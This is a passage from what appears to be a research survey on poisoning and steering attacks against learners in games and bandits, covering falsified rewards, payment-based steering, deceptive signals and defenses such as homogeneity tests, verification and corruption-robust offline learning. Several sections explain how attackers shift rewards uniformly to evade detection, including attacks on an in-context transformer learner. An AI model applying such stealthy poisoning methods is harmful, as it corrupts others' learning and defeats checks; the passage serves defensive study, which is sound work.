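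The smallest total change an attacker must make to the payoffs in each round to sustain a target is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. This sum is zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium. In the three-player volunteer's dilemma, if the target is for everyone to volunteer, each player would gain 1 by declining, so the attacker must change the payoffs by a total of at least 3 in every round.

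Ma and colleagues' attack changes no payoffs once everyone volunteers, so Wu describes it as an implementation with a price of zero. That is true only if the outsider may also impose fines, which Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out. The other difference is that learners have to discover the target, so an attacker has to change payoffs while they explore, even if the final price is zero.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, combine the two settings by paying players who are still learning. In a stag hunt, for example, two players each choose to hunt or gather. Both get 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. The game has one equilibrium where both hunt and another where both gather. If a designer pays a lone hunter slightly more than 2, hunting becomes dominant, and once both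 players hunt, the designer pays nothing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of play, but that the average payment per round can shrink to zero as play continues. For a pure equilibrium of a one-shot game, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. The designer cannot reach some mixed equilibria with payments alone. If the designer can also recommend actions privately, following the recommendation becomes a pure strategy in a larger game, and the same method works.

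Unlike an attacker's false reports, the designer's payments change what the players actually earn. Suppose a player gains 1 by declining to volunteer while two others do. A regulator who fines this player 1.67 leaves them with −0.67. A saboteur could instead falsify the player's records to show −0.67, but the player would still have the 1 they gained.

An attacker who can falsify results can imitate any payment by adding the same amount to the reported payoff, as long as the total stays believable, so methods for steering players with payments also work as attacks. But limits on payments don't necessarily apply to attackers, because false reports can lower payoffs as well as raise them.

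### Steering without knowing the game or the learners

When a designer doesn't know what the players want, raising the payment for an action until they start to choose it can fail if the players are learning, because their choices also reflect payments from many earlier rounds. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the designer learn too.

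Suppose a single player values action A at 0.4 more than action B, and the designer doesn't know this. In each round, the designer adjusts the payments to make the player's total payoff as low as possible. If A is still better after counting the payments, the player chooses it more often, so the designer shifts payment from A to B. If B becomes better, the designer shifts payment back to A. On average, the payment for B settles 0.4 above the payment for A, which reveals the player's preference. With several players, private signals let the designer study one player at a time.

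Reaching a precision of ε takes a number of rounds that grows in proportion to 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of joint actions. The method recovers only the payoff differences between a player's own actions, but those are all that matter for the player's choices. The designer can then steer the players. Counting payments as a cost, the method's long-run average falls short of the best that a designer who knows the game could achieve by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4). The learning is expensive because the total payment it requires is roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

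*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies very large populations of similar players, where each player's reward depends on how the whole population behaves. The designer doesn't know the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states, but can observe how the population is distributed over states and actions, and the experience of one randomly chosen player per round.

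Widmer and colleagues prove that the population's total shortfall from the designer's goal grows more slowly than T, as does the amount paid beyond a baseline scheme that holds the population at the target. The baseline can require payments in every round if the players would otherwise prefer something else. The guarantee requires that players have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just overall, and that the population's behavior doesn't affect the chances of moving between states.

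*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who knows the game but not how the players learn. The players' next strategies depend only on their current strategies and rewards. In the stag hunt, a player whose opponent hunts with probability q prefers hunting only if q is above 2/3. Below that, the designer has to pay the player more than 2 − 3q for hunting to make it the better choice. The payment can therefore fall as the players hunt more often, but the designer doesn't know in advance how quickly that will happen.

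Huang and colleagues give the designer a finite list of possible learning rules and assume that the players' true rule is on it. Before meeting the real players, the designer simulates every rule on the list to train a payment plan that responds to what the players have done so far. The designer gets only one attempt with the real players, since they can't be reset. The guarantee no longer applies if the true rule isn't on the list.

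### False reports to a single player

Falsifying one player's results can change how every player acts. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study strongly monotone games, which have continuous actions and a single equilibrium that suitable learning algorithms find.

In one example, two firms produce quantities x₁ and x₂ at no cost and sell at a price of 1 − x₁ − x₂. At equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. In each round, the attacker shows firm 1 the profit it would have earned by producing 0.1 more than it did, with an adjustment that depends on x₂. This lowers firm 1's best reply by 0.1. Firm 1 ends up producing 0.2 and firm 2 produces 0.4. Firm 1's profit falls to 0.08, while firm 2's rises to 0.16, even though the attacker never altered firm 2's results.

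Yao and colleagues choose the adjustment so that the false profit equals the true profit at the new resting point. As in Ma and colleagues' attack, the attacker's changes shrink once the players reach that point, and their total grows more slowly than T. The new point isn't an equilibrium of the true game, since firm 1 would earn more by producing 0.3. Holding the firms there with payments alone would require a total payment proportional to T.

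The attack works on any algorithm that converges at a known rate in these games, provided the victim's payoff function is smooth enough. The attacker has to falsify less when the players learn faster. Yao and colleagues show that players using two such algorithms can tolerate more corruption if they learn more slowly, so players can gain some protection by giving up speed.

### A player who biases what another learns

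In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), players influence one another's learning programs with real payments. They can also use deception. The attacker in McMahan and colleagues' *Inception* lies about their own payoffs, but *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that a player can mislead another without reporting anything false.

Their players also have continuous actions and see only their own results. To find out which way to move, each player adds a small random step to their current action and checks whether the result improves. This works if the players' steps are independent, because the effects of the other player's steps then average out. But suppose player 2 receives a leaked signal about player 1's step before acting, and adds c times that signal to their own. Player 1 then mistakes part of player 2's influence for the effect of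 their own step. On average, player 1 estimates the effect of their own action as

(true effect of player 1's action) + c · Γ · (effect of player 2's action on player 1)

plus a small error that vanishes as the steps get smaller. Γ measures how closely the signal tracks player 1's step. Tang and colleagues call the point where the players then settle the deceptive Nash equilibrium.

In the example with two firms, suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's steps exactly (Γ = 1) and c = 0.5. Whenever firm 1 tries producing slightly more, firm 2 also produces more, by half as much on average. The price then falls further than it otherwise would, so firm 1 concludes that expanding doesn't pay. Firm 1 settles at an output of 0.25 and firm 2 at 0.375. Firm 2's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.141, and firm 1's falls to 0.094. With c = −0.5, the deception would instead lower firm 2's profit to 0.0625.

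Tang and colleagues prove that the players approach the shifted equilibrium as long as c isn't too large. If the original equilibrium lies inside the range of allowed actions, a small c shifts it whenever the signal is correlated with the victim's current step and the deceiver's action affects the victim's payoff in a direction the signal reveals. The deceiver can profit if the victim's changed behavior also affects the deceiver's payoff and c has the right sign.

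The signal can be noisy and incomplete. In a simulation with two shared resources, player 2 received a noisy signal in only 75% of rounds and used c = 0.8. Player 2's long-run cost still fell from about −8.1 to −9.3.

The suggested defenses all break the link between the signal and the step that player 1 actually takes. One is to delay the signal to player 2 by a round, so that it carries no information about the current step. Player 1 can also reverse the step at random after the leak, or draw a new one. In the simulation, each of these three defenses brought the players back close to the true equilibrium. But reversing or redrawing the step helps only if player 1 can still change it after the leak, so neither would work against a deceiver who sees the final action in time to respond.

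## Detecting and tolerating a poisoned record

Players who suspect someone has edited their record can look for signs of tampering or use a method that does reasonably well even if some entries are false. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no defenses for multiple players learning from a poisoned record. Other researchers have since proved guarantees for this case, but the detection work described here concerns a single learner.

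### Traces an attack can leave

The simplest sign of poisoning is a payoff that cannot occur. In Wu and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the attack leaves rock beating paper by 0.01, which is impossible in a real round. Players who know the rules that well don't need a record to learn the payoffs, so the check is useful only to players who know which payoffs are possible but not how often each occurs. An attacker can evade it by using only possible payoffs.

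A pure equilibrium can also look suspicious, depending on the size of the game. If all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, a game in which one player has m actions and the other has n has a pure equilibrium with probability m!·n!/(m + n − 1)!. This is 2/3 with two actions per player, 30% with three, 4% with five and about 1 in 9,200 with ten. A pure equilibrium in a two-by-two game is therefore not a warning sign unless the players have other reasons to expect a mixed one. Turn-based games such as chess and Go always have a pure equilibrium, so finding one there is not a warning sign either.

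Players can also compare the recorded actions with the recorded payoffs. If experienced players showed heads half the time, but the payoffs make heads clearly better, something is wrong. The comparison fails if the recorded players were choosing at random to explore the game.

A fourth sign is a change in how payoffs vary. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a test for this. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions, called arms, and sees only the chosen arm's reward. Many attacks push down the rewards of unwanted arms by varying amounts, so an arm's rewards no longer look like draws from one distribution. After n rewards from an arm, the learner draws an interval around their average, extending in each direction by

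β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn² / 3δ) )

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and δ is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. If no single number lies in all of an arm's intervals so far, the learner raises the alarm.

Wang and colleagues' simulations used σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with 10 or 30 arms. With 10 arms, β(1) is 0.36 and β(100) is 0.056. Suppose an arm's first reward is 0.8 and its average after 100 rewards is 0.3. The first interval runs from 0.44 to 1.16 and the second from 0.24 to 0.36. They don't overlap, so the learner raises the alarm. In the simulations, the test caught a standard attack with high probability, usually before the learner had chosen the target arm many times.

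The test misses an attacker who lowers all of an arm's rewards by the same amount, because the rewards then vary exactly as before. Wang and colleagues built an attack that does this. It is weakest against the first arm the learner tries, because it leaves that arm's first reward unchanged. The attacker can lower that arm's average to at most about 0.36 below this first reward without raising an alarm. Stealthy attacks on two common learning algorithms therefore usually fail if the first reward exceeded the target arm's true average by more than about 0.36.

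Someone who edits a finished record doesn't have this problem, because they see every payoff before changing any. If players ran the test on each joint action in the record, it would detect uneven edits but not a constant shift. The test assumes that payoffs always come from the same distribution, so it could also raise false alarms if the stakes had really risen over time.

### Why a small total change can be easy to see

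Wu and colleagues' attacker keeps the total change to the payoffs small partly to avoid detection. But one attack can be much easier to detect than another with the same total change.

Suppose a record has 100 rounds of one joint action, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker wants to raise the average payoff by 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every payoff changes the record by 50 in total and leaves the pattern of variation intact. Adding 2.5 to 20 of the payoffs also changes it by 50, but those 20 now lie about five standard deviations above the rest. If the payoffs were wins and losses of 1 and −1, adding 0.5 to each would produce impossible values, so the attacker would do better to turn 25 losses into wins, which also changes the record by 50.

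An attack that changes the recorded payoffs by a larger total can be harder to detect. In the earlier matching pennies example with cautious players, the smallest successful attack changed the recorded payoffs by a total of 584 when the record had 100 rounds of each joint action, and by 23,512 when it had 10,000. But the attack on the short record moved the average payoffs by 5.84 in total, and the attack on the long one by only 2.35. Players with independent information about the payoffs would therefore notice the attack on the short record more easily.

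### Checking the record against clean data

Such information could come from a trusted sample, for example rounds that the players replay themselves. The average of n clean observations typically misses the true payoff by about σ/√n, so to notice that an average has shifted by Δ, the players need n to be of order σ²/Δ². A standard test with a 5% risk of false alarm and a 90% chance of detection needs about 10.5σ²/Δ² observations if the record itself is very long. With σ = 1:

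| Shift in the average | Clean observations needed |
|---|---|
| **1** | 11 |
| **0.5** | 42 |
| **0.1** | 1,050 |
| **0.01** | 105,000 |

With normally distributed noise and only 100 observations, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test for a shift of 0.1 add up to at least 62%. A short record also limits detection. If an average comes from only 100 recorded rounds, chance alone typically moves it by 0.1, so a clean sample of any size cannot reliably show that someone shifted it by that amount.

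The players can ignore shifts too small to install the target. To make both players show heads in ordinary matching pennies, the attacker has to close a gap of 2 between two averages, plus a margin of 0.1. Even if the attacker splits the change equally, each average moves by 1.05. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the players have at least a 90% chance of detecting this with 13 clean rounds of each of the four joint actions, or 52 in total, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The same 52 rounds are enough for any long record.

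Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a similar threshold for a single learner. Their test still shows which targets are possible when the attacker can change each reward by at most a fixed amount. In environments with finitely many states and actions, it reproduces an earlier result that the attack works only if this amount exceeds a critical value. A learner that could reliably rule out changes above that value would be safe from the attack.

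A mixed target close to the true equilibrium needs much smaller shifts. To make player 1 show heads 60% of the time while player 2 keeps to 50%, the attacker can move each of the four averages by 0.2. The players then need about 357 clean rounds of each joint action, or 1,430 in total, to notice the shifts. Low stakes also help the attacker. With payoffs of 0.01 and −0.01, shifts of about 0.01 are enough to make both players show heads. Noticing them takes about 143,000 clean rounds of each joint action, which the players have little reason to gather for such small payoffs.

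### Paying for verified rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit learner that can pay to see the true reward in any round it chooses, for example through an audit or a secure channel. The attacker can change the reward in every unverified round to any value between 0 and 1.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward until the learner has identified the best arm with high confidence. The learner then chooses that arm for the rest of the T rounds and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence its choices. The number of verifications is of order (log T)/Δ² for each inferior arm, where Δ is now the difference between its average reward and the best arm's. If the difference is 0.1, this is about 1,400 for a million rounds and only about 2,100 for a billion,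 ignoring constants.

The learner's regret is of order log T, the same order as without an attack. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this with substantially fewer than log T verifications. Secure-ETC has a small chance of never finishing its search for the best arm. A second method, Secure-UCB, avoids this by mixing verified and unverified rounds throughout.

If the learner has a fixed limit of B verifications, the regret of any method against an attacker without limits is at least of order T·√(K/B) in the worst case. The 1/Δ² rule explains why. With two arms and 200 verifications, the learner sees 100 true rewards from each arm, barely enough to detect a difference of 0.1. If it picks the wrong arm, it loses 0.1 in every round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. When each verification counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of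 order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

If the attacker has a limited budget too, the learner can do better. Secure-BARBAR compares each arm's average with its verified rewards and cuts the average back if the two differ too much. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, its regret is at most the smaller of C and T/√B, where C is the total change the attacker makes. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this bound stops growing once the attacker's changes total 10,000. The guarantee covers attackers who must choose their changes before seeing which arm the learner picks.

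Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with states to future work, and they don't consider games. Verification in a game must also cover what each player would earn by deviating. But if the players can choose which rounds to verify, checking a proposed equilibrium takes less data than learning the game from scratch. They can compute an equilibrium from the suspicious record, then try each of player 1's actions against player 2's proposed strategy, and each of player 2's actions against player 1's. Player 1's highest average payoff in the first set minus player 1's lowest in the second is an estimate of the gap.

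With ten actions per player, checking a proposed equilibrium takes 20 averages, even if the equilibrium is mixed. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the players can measure the gap to within 0.1 with 95% probability by using about 5,350 verified rounds for each average, or 107,000 in total. Estimating all 100 payoffs to the same standard takes about 664,000 rounds. However, a large gap shows only that the proposed strategies are wrong, so the players still have to find better ones.

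### Learning from a partly false record

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the players have no clean data to check against. The attacker inspects the record and replaces only a fraction ε of the entries, but with anything they like. The attacker can change states, actions and next states as well as payoffs, and so has more freedom per entry than Wu and colleagues' attacker.

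Nika and colleagues study games described by d linear features. For games written out as tables, d is the number of combinations of a state and a joint action. They prove that for any learning method, some game and attack make the gap at least of order H·d·ε with probability at least 1/4.

A simplified version of their proof shows where d comes from. A record has 4,000 entries, 100 for each of 40 combinations, and an attacker can change 1% of them, or 40 entries. Player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 wins either 0 or 1. In the true game, player 1 wins 20% of the time after left and 40% after right, so player 2 should choose left. The attacker changes 40 of the zeros for left into ones, so that player 1 appears to win 60% of the time after left. The record now looks exactly like an honest record of a second game, in which right is the better choice.

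Since player 2 can't tell the two games apart, any choice is a mistake in one of them. Choosing left half the time is the safest option, and it still loses an average of 0.1 in either game. The attacker controls only 1% of the record but 40% of the entries that matter, and this share grows with d. A longer record wouldn't help player 2, because the number of entries in the attacker's 1% would grow with it. The factor H appears because the full proof puts the choice in a state where the players remain for most of the episode.

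Nika and colleagues' method adapts the cautious approach described earlier, in which each player solves a game adjusted by bonuses. It estimates the Q function with robust regression, which limits the influence of a small share of extreme entries. When the method needs a bonus, it sets one that accounts for possible corruption as well as chance.

How well this works depends on coverage, and on whether it survives the attack. An attacker who can relabel entries may remove a rare joint action from the record altogether. The table shows how much corruption can add to the gap, leaving out constants and logarithms:

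| Required coverage | What the attacker may change | Addition to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **All features, after the attack** | Anything | H²dε |
| **The equilibrium and deviations by one player, after the attack** | Payoffs and next states | H²dε |
| **The same, but only before the attack** | Anything | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| **The same, if no feature list is too close to zero** | Anything | H²d³ε |

The first two bounds exceed the theoretical minimum only by a factor of H. The last depends optimally on ε, but it is smaller than the third only if ε is below 1/d³, which is 0.1% for ten features. As the record gets longer, the part of each bound due to ordinary sampling error shrinks, but the part due to corruption does not.

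The players also need to know roughly how large ε is, unless the record covers all features. Nika and colleagues show that for any method that finds an equilibrium given enough clean data, there are two games such that, however small ε is, the method's gap is at least 1/2 in one of them with probability at least 1/4. A method that succeeds with clean data must eventually rely on rare entries, which are the easiest for an attacker to forge. Players who know ε can discount anything that rests on too small a share of the record.

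The paper contains theorems but no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the hidden constants are in practice.

### What a small gap does and does not prevent

A guaranteed limit on the gap rules out every target whose gap in the true game is larger. In ordinary matching pennies, the gap is 2 if both players always show heads, so players guaranteed a gap of at most 0.1 can't end up playing that way. Each must show heads with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55.

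When the stakes are low, the same guarantee constrains behavior much less. With payoffs of 0.05 and −0.05, any pair of strategies satisfies it. In Nika and colleagues' proof, too, the two games that the players can't tell apart have different equilibria, so a small amount of corruption can make player 2 switch actions.

The guarantee protects the players' payoffs from saboteurs, but it doesn't stop someone who only wants to influence what the players do. Every equilibrium has a gap of zero, so if a game has several, even a perfect guarantee would not stop an attacker from steering the players to a particular one.

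### Why the attacks and the guarantees don't conflict

Wu and colleagues let the attacker change every payoff in the record, but penalize the changes. This attacker can always succeed if players use plain averages and the record contains every joint action. Nika and colleagues instead limit how many entries the attacker can change. Matching pennies shows how much difference this limit makes.

Suppose a record has 1,000 rounds of each joint action, or 4,000 in total, with payoffs of 1 and −1. Reported payoffs can range from −3 to 3, the players use plain averages, and the attacker wants both players to show heads with a margin of 0.1. The attacker has to close a gap of 2.1 between two averages. Each edit can change one payoff by at most 4, so the attack takes at least 525 edits, or 13% of the record.

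An attacker limited to 1% can make 40 edits, enough to raise the average for heads against tails by at most 0.16. Player 1 would then show heads with probability 0.52 and player 2 with probability 0.48, giving a gap of 0.083 in the true game. Even plain averages protect the players reasonably well here, because payoffs are bounded and every joint action is common. If payoffs were unbounded, a single false entry could move an average by any amount.

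The protection disappears if an important joint action is rare. If only 40 of the 4,000 rounds were heads against tails, the attacker could set all 40 payoffs to 3, and players who used plain averages would both show heads. The full-coverage bound in Nika and colleagues' theorem accounts for this by dividing ε by a measure of how well the record covers the least covered features. The quotient equals dε only if coverage is even.

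Limits on the number of edits also make detection easier. With 525 edits, the record would show payoffs of 3 in about half of the rounds of heads against tails and −1 in the rest, which is easy to notice. The attacker could avoid this pattern by raising all 1,000 payoffs by 2.1, but that changes 25% of the record. Using both a homogeneity test and a robust method therefore restricts the attacker more than either defense would alone.

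### Records of preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to any number of players and to records that contain judgments instead of payoffs. The attacker can again replace a fraction ε of the entries, including the judgments.

The players first infer each other's rewards from the judgments, using a method that leaves out the worst-fitting entries. They then estimate the Q functions robustly and choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. If the record covers all features, the gap due to corruption is nearly proportional to ε. If it covers only an equilibrium and deviations from it by one player, the gap grows like √ε. Nika and colleagues leave open whether this rate can be improved.

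The theorem for full coverage contains a factor of e^H, where H is the number of periods, but the paper's summary of its bounds doesn't show this factor. It is about 22,000 for ten periods, so the bound is useful only for short games or extremely small ε.

Both methods are also impractical because they have to compare all possible joint policies. If the players accept a coarse correlated equilibrium, which relies on a mediator, a third method keeps the √ε guarantee and runs in quasi-polynomial time, only moderately slower than polynomial. Like the 2024 paper, this one contains no experiments.

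### Players who learn while they play

Three papers study corruption in games that players learn by playing. In *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024), the corruption comes from players who depart from the learning algorithm they are supposed to use. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's departures add regret that grows only with the square root of their total size, so departures totaling 10,000 add about 100, ignoring constants. The players don't need to know in advance how much corruption to expect.

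*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) also allows for corrupted payoffs. Under any algorithm, the damage from a player's own corruption can grow in proportion to the total corruption of that player. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that the players' strategies still converge to the set of Nash equilibria if the total corruption stays finite however long the game lasts.

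These results are consistent with Ma and colleagues' successful attack on players while they learn. The attack's total change to payoffs, counting only the payoffs of actions the players take, grows without limit, although more slowly than the number of rounds. In the model with corrupted payoffs, the players see how well each of their actions would have done, so an attacker would also have to falsify the payoffs of unused actions in every round.

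### Training a learner against attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a defense instead of designing one by hand. They start from a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that has learned to solve many related tasks. In a new task, the network's weights stay fixed, and it chooses each action by reading a log of its earlier actions and rewards. An attacker can therefore mislead it by falsifying the rewards in the log, without interfering with its training.

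The defense, AT-DPT, adds a training stage with 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In each round, the network works on every task while its attacker replaces a fraction ε of the rewards. Each attacker then learns to reduce the network's true reward, with a penalty for changes that exceed a budget. The network learns to predict the best action from the falsified log, using correct answers that the researchers supply.

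The main tests use bandits with five arms, each with an average reward between 0 and 1, and attackers who falsify 40% of the rewards. The table gives the regret over 500 choices, which would be about 167 if the player chose at random.

| Method | Attack trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AT-DPT** | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| **The same network without the extra training** | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
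| **Thompson sampling, a standard method** | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| **crUCB, which discards extreme rewards** | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT does far better than the other three against trained attackers, but slightly worse than all of them against an attack that shifts each arm's rewards by a random amount.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the network benefits from having learned what typical tasks look like. If every arm's average lies between 0 and 1, a reward of 3 is probably false. The network may therefore have learned its own version of the check for impossible payoffs.

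The defense is weaker against adaptive attackers, who adjust to what the network has done so far. A network trained against fixed attackers had a regret of 88.1 when it faced an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Regret under attack also rose, from 24.2 to 41.2, when 30% of the answers used in training named the second-best arm instead of the best.

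In a small grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 per episode against attackers trained against it. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, earned 229 against its own attackers and needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid. Without an attack, the extra training reduced the network's reward from 307 to 267.

All of these tests involve a single learner. To train such a network for games, researchers would have to supply equilibrium strategies as the correct answers, and a mixed equilibrium has no single best action for the network to predict.
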